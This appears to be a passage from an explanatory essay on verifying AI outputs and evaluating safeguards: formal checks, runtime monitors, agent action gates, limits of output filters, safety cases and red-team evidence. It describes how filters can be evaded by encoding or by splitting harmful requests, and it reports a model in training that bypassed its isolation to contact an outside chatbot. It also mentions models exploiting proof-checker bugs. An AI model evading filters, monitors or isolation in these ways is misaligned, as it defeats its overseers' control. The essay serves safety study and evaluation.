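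*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists non-deception as a separate property from truthfulness and calibration. Anthropic measures part of non-deception in an automated audit before each release, in which other models hold thousands of test conversations with the new one. The audit scores "important omissions", which are failures to mention facts the user would clearly find important, separately from misrepresentations of a file or an earlier message. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs much less than earlier models did, but was broadly similar to them on omissions. A checker looking for omissions in live traffic would need to read the full source as well as the reply, and judge what that user needed to know.

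## What a runtime check can guarantee

A program that compares a reply with web pages can misinterpret either one, but a program can determine with certainty whether a reply is under 200 words or contains a name from a list. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call rules about such properties syntactic. A ban on a fixed list of slurs is one example. Semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities, depend on what the text means.

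Most policies contain both kinds. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A program can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient just by keeping a running total. Enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder, because the program can look up the recipient on a list, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires judgment. Only the payment limit allows a guarantee, meaning that the check never errs as long as its stated assumptions hold.

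### Enforcing a format during generation

The simplest guarantee is about the output's form. In constrained generation, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output at each step. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no". The model gives a probability of 30% to "yes", 10% to "no" and 60% to words that would begin an explanation. Restricting the model to the two accepted answers raises "yes" to 75% and "no" to 25%. Every finished output is valid because the model can't choose an invalid token. With a longer format, the output can still be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit partway through.

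The guarantee doesn't cover the content. In this example, the model may have been about to explain why neither answer was right, and the constraint made "yes" the likely output instead. An "unknown" option would help, but the model's answer could still be wrong.

Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme version of a runtime check, in which the system can output only texts from a pre-approved set. A chatbot limited to 500 replies that a person has read can't produce an unexpected one, but it also can't do most of what people use language models for.

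### Checking answers against written rules

Many business rules, such as the conditions for a refund, are more complicated than a format but still precise. AWS sells Automated Reasoning checks for rules like these. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the system works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models translate the operator's policy document into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then tests whether the rules force the answer to be true.

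An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but using a discount costs $10.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and come in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. This is correct if the visitor doesn't use credits. The discount reduces the $37.50 fee to $22.50, the $10 charge brings it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. With credits, the fee is higher, about $38.13, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. The total is then about $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. The solver found both cases and reported that the chatbot's answer was consistent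 with the rules but did not follow from them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. The matching figure in An and colleagues' paper measures what they call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. In 1,131 of these, the answer did follow from the policy.

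| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − (10 wrong approvals ÷ 1,689 decisions) | 99.4% |
| Precision | 169 correct approvals ÷ 179 approvals | 94.4% |
| Recall | 169 correct approvals ÷ 1,131 valid answers | 14.9% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 717 correct decisions ÷ 1,689 decisions | about 42% |

AWS's phrase sounds most like a description of recall, which was about 15%. A check that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining. Soundness also depends on how good the chatbot's answers are. The system wrongly approved 1.8% of the answers that didn't follow from the policy, so its soundness would be 98.2% if none of the answers followed from the policy and would approach 100% as the chatbot improved.

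An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in regulated industries, because an answer that fails the check can go back to the model for revision or to a person, while a wrong approval could cost a customer money. The argument is reasonable, but the logical check has only a modest advantage over a simpler method. On the same test, a panel of three judge models made 366 correct approvals and 30 wrong ones, so 92.4% of its approvals were right, compared with 94.4% for the logical check. The logical check takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

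The logical check did much better when a model used its feedback to revise answers. The test included 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, three of the other methods had approved answers to all 14, while the logical check had approved an answer to one.

The solver's deductions are reliable, so most of the wrong approvals probably come from the translations. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with logic, argues that a system keeps its guarantee if a language model proposes statements and a sound solver certifies them, but has only a probabilistic guarantee if a trained model certifies them. Amazon's system falls between these cases because the solver certifies a logical statement, but language models translate the customer's answer into that statement.

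The policy may also lack a variable for the detail that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. The check may approve this claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

### Running code and checking proofs

An operator can test code that a model writes by running it. Unit tests compare a program's output with the expected result on chosen inputs, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) counts them as one way to specify what a program must do. Passing a test shows only that the code gives the expected result on the inputs tested. For example, a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year.

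No general procedure can fill this gap. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Glukhov and colleagues apply this to filters that look for malicious code. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but note that general verification is also hard in practice. The theorem doesn't rule out proving a fact about one particular program.

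Formal proofs offer the strongest guarantee. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The checker can be far less capable than the model that wrote the proof, because checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took a great deal.

The largest demonstration came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely related to the prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

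*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof had no extra assumptions. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes.

Using several kernels protects against bugs in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being told to, but he wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. It also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

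### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

A kernel establishes that a theorem is true, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. People therefore had to understand only that statement and its definitions, while the kernels checked the 17 million lines.

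The match isn't always this close. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examined a release of 722 mathematics papers by OpenAI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38, or roughly one in eight, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

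The same gap exists for deployed models. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean to prove that a procedure for admitting an agent's actions enforces a formal policy. Its guarantees depend on that policy and on trusted inputs. If a manager wants to limit refunds to $50 but the formal policy sets the limit at $500, the procedure will admit a $400 refund because it complies with the formal policy.

Programs can find some mistakes in the formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions into rules. A parser looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a judge model assesses whether the rules match what the instructions mean. Ray shows that even the parser's part is impossible in some rule languages. If a language has two counters that can rise, fall and be compared with zero, no program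 can tell for every policy whether it would ever block anything. This check becomes possible if the counters can only rise and the language meets some other restrictions. Those counters are enough for spending limits and quotas.

Sometimes the original document is too ambiguous to have one correct formal translation. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the formal version of an airline's refund policy. The policy offered a possible refund for delays of five hours or more but didn't make clear whether passengers who had taken the flight anyway could claim it, which only the airline can settle. On 62 test cases, the corrections raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated both wrong approvals. The researchers had access to about two-thirds of the cases while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

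### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor that checks text as a model generates it has to act before it knows how the text will end. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied this problem for computer programs, using monitors that watch a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each happen at a definite step and can't be undone by anything that comes later. A ban on naming a competitor is a safety property in this technical sense, even though it has nothing to do with danger.

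In one of Schneider's examples, a policy prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send a message.

Now suppose the medical chatbot must follow every dose with a warning. A dose alone doesn't break this rule, because the warning may still come. But if the monitor lets the dose through, the reply may end without a warning. To enforce the rule, a monitor that can only stop text would therefore have to stop every reply at the dose, including replies that would have gone on to give the warning.

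With a deadline, the violation would happen at a definite moment. Schneider applies this solution to the rule that no user should wait forever for a resource, which a monitor can enforce once somebody sets a maximum waiting time. A deadline works badly for the chatbot. If the warning must come within 30 words, the user has already read the dose when the deadline passes, and stopping the reply then prevents the warning from appearing. A better rule is that no dose may appear before a warning. A monitor can easily enforce this because it only has to record whether the warning has appeared.

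The operator could also use a more powerful monitor, one that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses such monitors. The monitor can hold back the text from the dose onwards and release it when the warning arrives. If the reply ends without a warning, the monitor can discard the held text or add a standard warning.

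Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it releases obeys the rule. This definition is stricter than that of An and colleagues, who express soundness as a percentage. Ligatti and colleagues also require the monitor to be transparent, meaning that it preserves anything that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by blocking everything.

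| Rule | Monitor that can only stop the text | Monitor that can also hold back and edit |
|---|---|---|
| Never name a competitor on this list | Can enforce | Can enforce |
| A warning must follow every dose | Can't enforce | Can enforce |
| A customer's nationality must not affect the advice | Can't enforce | Can't enforce |

A monitor cannot enforce the rule about nationality because the rule compares the reply with what the chatbot would have written to somebody else, and the monitor sees only the actual reply. Schneider makes the same point about leaks of secret information, which depend on how the output would have changed if the secret had been different.

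Because every chatbot reply ends eventually, a monitor can hold back the whole reply until it is finished, then release it only if it obeys a rule. This can enforce any rule for which a program can decide whether a complete reply obeys it, provided that an empty reply would also obey it, but the reply can't be streamed.

Holding back doesn't work for actions that affect the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't pretend to send it, wait for the response and then decide whether it should have been sent.

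### Fallible judges and agents that react

Ray extends this theory to gates that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. With perfect information, a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can represent. It can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it can't undo a payment, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enable it to enforce any more rules.

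In practice, a gate often relies on a judge model that sometimes misjudges, for example, whether an email contains personal information. The gate then no longer provides a guarantee and must trade off false alarms against missed violations. Only better information can improve that trade-off.

That trade-off alone can't predict how a gate will perform, because performance also depends on what the agent does after being blocked. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical error rates. After a block, one system stops safely, while the other attempts a new violation. No amount of data from unguarded runs can distinguish them, so an operator has to test the agent with the gate in place.

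Ray ran such a test with 949 episodes per condition, in which an attacker tried to hijack the agent:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Strict | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Lenient | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked more than three-quarters of the agent's actions and reduced completed tasks by more than a quarter. The lenient gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. When Ray repeated the 389-task comparison with the lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it.

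A gate can do better if it uses what has already happened in the episode. In a small theoretical model where an agent can retry after a block, Ray calculated the lowest possible cost of keeping unsafe episodes to 5%. The cost was 0.55 for a gate with a full memory of the episode and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

### Why no output filter can be complete

A complete filter would stop every harmful use of a model's replies and still leave the model useful. The argument that no such filter exists has three premises:

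1. Whether a reply is harmful depends on its meaning, which no program can determine in every case.
2. A filter can't always recognise harm in a model's output, especially if the filter is less capable than the model.
3. Replies that are harmless separately can combine into something harmful.

Rice's theorem supports the premise about meaning when the reply is a program. Glukhov and colleagues have another result for ordinary text. They assume that a model can convert its output into another form on request, that the user may be able to convert it back in a way the filter doesn't know, and that converted text counts as harmful whenever the original would. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the output can't tell harmless text from disguised harmful text, so a consistent policy must allow everything or nothing.

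Real systems don't fully meet these assumptions. Models make mistakes when they convert text, and an exchange classifier also reads the request for the conversion. Glukhov and colleagues reply that models with software tools make fewer of these mistakes, and that working out what a complicated instruction will produce can be as hard as working out what a program does.

The premise about recognising harm rests on a proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. Even a filter with more computing power can fail if the model and the attacker share a secret. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of practical computation, can then tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues also show that filters that rewrite prompts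 instead of rejecting them fail if a hidden watermark in the text can survive the rewriting. Editing makes the dosage rule enforceable because the monitor can recognise a missing warning, but it doesn't help a filter that can't recognise the harm.

One objection is that the models Ball and colleagues describe are contrived. They reply that, in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial later led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a theoretical flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal over $60 million. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the proofs, but it doesn't show that any current model behaves like the ones in them.

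They argue that a fully capable filter could replace the model, and they apply this point to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard powerful agents with a separate AI that explains the world but takes no actions. One answer is that an AI built only to explain can't do the agent's work.

The premise about combining replies requires the weakest assumptions and is probably the most important in practice. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a user can ask for the parts in separate conversations and either knows how they fit together or can learn this from the model. Even a filter that judged each reply perfectly would then not limit what the user could assemble. But someone who already knows how the parts fit needs less help from the model, so the model may add less danger than one would expect from the finished product.

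Together, these results are strong evidence that no filter that judges the text of one exchange at a time can catch every harmful reply. But a filter that missed only one harmful reply in a million would still be very useful.

### Protection without completeness

Developers can build checks to which some of the assumptions in these proofs don't apply. Ball and colleagues' conclusion covers filters outside the model that have no access to its architecture and weights. It doesn't cover probes, which read the model's activations and so use the results of computation that an outside filter lacks the compute to repeat. But no theorem shows that access to the activations is enough for a guarantee, and Google's probe for Gemini still missed many disguised attacks.

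Reviewing an account's conversations together, as OpenAI does, can reveal that several harmless requests are parts of one harmful project. But a user can open several accounts or get some of the parts from another company's model.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. Antivirus software faces the same limit from Rice's theorem, but people use it anyway because it makes attacks harder. For language models, the researchers suggest access controls and user monitoring. An operator could, for example, restrict the most dangerous capabilities to verified professionals. An attacker would then have to defeat both the identity check and the filter, and either attempt could expose the account.

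Making attacks harder works best against people who have to succeed many times, such as spammers and fraudsters. Each success takes them time, and each attempt gives the operator another chance to notice them. It works less well when one success is enough to cause a disaster, because a determined group may be willing to work for months on a single jailbreak.

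## Evidence that the controls work

No filter can catch every harmful reply, so a company can show at most that its controls are good enough for a particular use. Engineers call justified confidence of this kind "assurance". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety assurance in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals as establishing and communicating confidence that a risk is low enough.

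If a classifier catches 99% of the harmful replies in a test set, that score describes only its performance on that set. Before anyone relies on the classifier to protect a chemistry tutoring site, they need reasons to think that the test replies resemble what an attacker would get from the tutor, that the site runs the version that was tested, and that the site can tolerate the remaining 1%. Complying with a rule doesn't supply these reasons, because a company can run every required test and still miss a danger the rule's writers never considered. Assurance also differs from safety, because an untested classifier may work very well even though nobody has grounds for trusting it.

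### A safety case for an output classifier

A safety case is a document that sets out the grounds for believing a system is safe. The UK formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes the scope in which the case holds.

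A company might put an exchange classifier on a general chatbot to stop it from helping people make chemical weapons. Its top claim might be that the guarded chatbot adds less than a stated amount to the yearly risk of a chemical attack. That claim holds only if several others do, and a reviewer should ask what would defeat each of them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
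| The added danger comes from novices who need help over many weeks | Expert analysis, tests of the unguarded model | One reply is enough, or the model also helps experts |
| The test questions cover what such people would ask | Review by chemists | Attackers take a route the chemists left out |
| Getting past the classifier takes a long time | Red-team records | Real attackers are more skilled or more determined |
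| The delay makes most attackers give up | Estimates of how long they persist | Attackers are more patient, or buy a working jailbreak |
| The live system is at least as strong as the tested one | Version records, repeated tests | The company has changed the model or the threshold |
| The company will fix a new jailbreak in time | Bounty reports, monitoring, drills | The jailbreak stays secret, or harm comes faster than the fix |

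The top claim depends on all six, so reviewers should be less confident in it than in any one of them. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each and considers them independent should be only about 74% sure that all six are true.

The table condenses *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which follows an imaginary developer from its first tests to a decision about release. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one way to connect scattered test results to that decision.

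The AI Security Institute's general guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or review some of the evidence. Stating the requirement first matters because a developer that has already seen its results can choose a requirement that they meet.

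### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Red-teamers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the delay prevents. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an "uplift model".

The evaluation starts with a novice who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and who works for more than two weeks on causing large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that such a person might make, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has gotten answered after each hour. Red-teamers keep their accounts when a real user would have lost one, but the developer adds a separate team's estimate of the time it would take to get another.

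The yearly risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage when one succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* weeks succeeds. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference, called the uplift, is the risk that the assistant adds.

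Safeguards lower the risk by slowing the attacker down:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes *Q* requests per week to an unguarded model needs *r/Q* weeks to make *r* requests. *E(r)* is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. If 50 requests take 10 weeks without safeguards and evasion takes another 10, the attacker needs 20 weeks to reach the same chance of success.

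In this invented example, safeguards double the time an attacker needs, and ten people a year attempt an attack. Five give up after 10 weeks and the other five after 20.

| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 3% | 0.20 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.4% | 1% | 0.07 |

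The unguarded assistant adds 0.18 successful attacks a year and the guarded one adds 0.05. The safeguards therefore remove 72% of the added risk and leave about one extra attack every 20 years. Red-teaming cannot determine whether that is acceptable, so somebody has to choose a limit.

The result is very sensitive to guesses about attackers. Clymer and colleagues assume, for example, that the number of attempts stays the same when the assistant becomes available, although a capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. They concede that some of their assumptions are false and say that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values. They describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In their finished safety case, the evidence for several important claims, including the claim that the test questions are representative, consists of the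 words "Expert assessment". A real case would need to give the experts' reasons, because a reviewer has to check them.

The example also depends on harm being slow. The imaginary developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In a simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was enough. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster in a few days, as may be possible with some cyberattacks, the correction could come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

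### Tests at the end, or care throughout

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. They say these cases argue that a system is safe because its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

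The criticism fits output classifiers well. A red-team result is easier to trust if the company can also explain how it chose the restricted topics, who checked the training labels, and what it did about weaknesses it found during development. A classifier that passed its tests for reasons nobody understood would be more likely to fail on an attack the testers didn't try. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade and nobody can yet do the equivalent for a language model. For now, developers of language models have to rely more on testing the finished system than engine makers do.

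One protection against paper safety is a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the argument. In the process Buhl and colleagues propose, the writer sends the safety case to a red team, which can reject it before the decision-maker sees it. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. The unsolved problems include how to word the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the outside commentator ailabwatch judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their biological safeguards, but not a full valid safety case.

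### What each kind of evidence can show

A single successful attack proves that a control has a weakness, no matter who finds it or how. When no attack succeeds, the strength of the evidence depends much more on who tested the control and how. The table ranks kinds of evidence, weakest first, by how much finding no successful attack should raise confidence that a control will resist a determined attacker.

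| Evidence | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The control rarely interferes with ordinary users | How attackers would respond to being blocked |
| Fixed benchmark | Known attacks no longer work | Attacks designed for this system |
| Hired red team | People of known skill failed in a known time | Whether they tried as hard as a real attacker |
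| Bug bounty | A varied group failed despite a reward | Who stayed away, and what they could have done |
| Testing by a government institute | Specialists with no stake in the release failed | What they would have found with more time or access |

Shadow deployment ranks as the weakest evidence only because the table is about determined attackers. It provides little evidence about them because real traffic contains few attacks, and a control that takes no action gives attackers nothing to react to. It is the best evidence available about false alarms because it uses the real traffic.

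Fixed benchmarks are inexpensive to run and repeatable, so they are useful for detecting when a new version is worse than the old one. But because their prompts stay the same, they don't test the controls against an attacker who rewords a failed request and tries again.

The number of hours a hired red team worked is weak evidence unless we also know who the testers were and what they stood to gain. Clymer and colleagues propose choosing testers with proven skill at evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, barring them from owning shares in the company and dropping those who perform poorly. Testers could also tackle the easiest questions first, combine parts of many replies and see a score after each submission. Real attackers lack some of these advantages, so if testers who have them still fail, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

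A bounty adds variety to the testing and can continue after release, but it can miss problems that specialists find, as the UK institute's progress against Fable 5 suggests. Results like this one justify government testers' place in the ranking. But these testers depend on the developer for access, and the public often learns of their findings from the developer's report.

Incident records don't fit the ranking, because a clean record may mean only that nobody noticed the failures. When they do contain failures, they are the only evidence about real misuse of the real system, and they also show how well people respond. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the timing of one case. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training, which should have had no internet access, found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring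 system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that figure leaves out the time people take to decide to give the order. To support a claim of quick response to jailbreaks, a safety case needs records of the whole delay.

### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

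Companies often report that testers found no universal jailbreak. This does not by itself show that none is practical, though readers tend to conclude that. The conclusion depends on several further premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

The testers would have to be at least as skilled as the attackers and anyone whose jailbreaks the attackers could obtain. Testers are probably at least as skilled as a novice, but a novice may be able to use a jailbreak that someone far more skilled has posted online or put up for sale. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting red-teamers search social media and black markets, and by having the developer buy any jailbreak on sale at a price a novice might pay.

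They would also need enough time. A thousand hours is only five weeks of full-time work for five people. The time each person spends matters as well as the total. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions from Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours, and a hundred people who each tried for ten hours might never have found it.

Incentives are harder to judge from outside. The largest reward Anthropic offered in its later classifier tests, $35,000, is more than the entire budget of Clymer's novice. But a criminal group or a government could pay more, and a skilled person with better-paid work may never enter the programme. Somebody who finds a jailbreak may also prefer to keep it rather than report it.

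Even a perfect test covers only one version of the system. Anthropic has changed both Fable 5's classifiers and its fallback model since launch. Each change may have been an improvement, but earlier results don't automatically apply to the new combination. Attackers' methods also change, and the AI Security Institute lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter for its testing.

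Finally, an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. Someone who has most of the necessary knowledge may be missing only two answers, and a technique that works on those two would be enough.

The clean result shows only that testers of a certain skill failed to break one version in a certain time for a certain reward, not that every attacker would fail. It is still valuable because it means that a casual attacker will probably fail and a serious one will need substantial resources, which is all that Clymer's argument requires.

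### Pass marks in China

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), sets numerical pass marks. The Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, including inciting the overthrow of the state, promoting terrorism, discrimination, breaches of privacy and the disclosure of trade secrets. Providers build banks of test questions, update them at least monthly and test the model on random samples.

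| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies free of all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The 90% threshold is in the main text, and the sample sizes and refusal thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods. People check one sample of replies, and software checks another using keywords or classifiers.

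The standard's best feature is its limit on wrongful refusals. The questions a general-purpose model must answer cover China's political system, culture, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health, all subjects on which a nervous developer would be tempted to make the model refuse everything. Clymer's safety case has no such limit, so a chatbot that refused every request would satisfy its top claim.

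However, an average over 31 risks can hide a complete failure on one of them. Some risks need only 20 questions each in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten questions on each of those risks. A model could fail all ten on one risk and lose only one percentage point. It could also fail every question on four of the risks that need 50 questions each and still score 90%. All failures count equally, so a reply that insults an occupation lowers the score as much as one that promotes terrorism.

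The percentage also doesn't measure how well output classifiers work, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model puts out before any further processing. A provider's score is therefore the same whether its classifier is excellent or broken. The pass marks don't measure resistance to attackers either, since they are based on prepared questions and nobody has to keep trying after a refusal. The standard separately requires providers to monitor inputs for malicious attacks. A preface to the English translation says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition in Chinese AI.

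### Staged reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI relies on argument rather than a fixed pass mark. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

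During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think training alone can yet reliably prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, it runs behind the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers that the public version will have. Before release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from this period and attacks the model with automated tools. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

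Releasing a model in stages addresses part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint, because evidence builds up before the public gets access. That evidence is better for some dangers than for others. Months of use by employees can reveal that a model takes actions nobody asked for, but employees have little reason to spend weeks looking for a jailbreak.

OpenAI has also committed to safety cases, though not yet mainly for output controls. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

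Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference from the Chinese approach. The first gives usable instructions for a weapon in response to 2 of every 100 requests for them. It would comfortably pass the Chinese test, but a competent safety reviewer would ask what catches those two replies and want evidence about the classifier. The second model is very safe but refuses a third of harmless questions about history and religion. It would fail the Chinese test, but a review concerned only with severe risk could approve it.

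OpenAI's approach is more exposed to bad judgement and self-interest than China's. The same company writes the argument, sets the standard of proof and gains from the release. If a reviewer accepted a weak estimate of how long attackers persist, outsiders would see no failed test. A Chinese regulator can at least repeat a test with new questions and compare the percentages.

### What the EU can demand

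The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It sets no numerical pass mark and largely leaves the form of the safety argument to the developer. Developers who sign a more detailed, voluntary code of practice write a general safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, which is close to a safety case. In many cases they must also involve independent evaluators.

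On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets the code and a similar Californian law. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules on systemic risk don't cover most of the failures that worry ordinary operators, such as an invented court case or a bank's assistant that recommends a competitor. But they could produce better evidence about the most serious misuse than anything now public. Government institutes have mostly tested models with the developer's cooperation,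 and a developer can refuse or limit access. The Commission can require access, but outsiders will learn from its evaluations only if it carries them out and publishes the results.

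## Measuring failures across billions of outputs

A company whose chatbot writes a billion replies can pay people to read only a tiny fraction of them. Verification at scale means assessing the rest, both by judging whether a particular reply is acceptable and by estimating what share of all replies is not.

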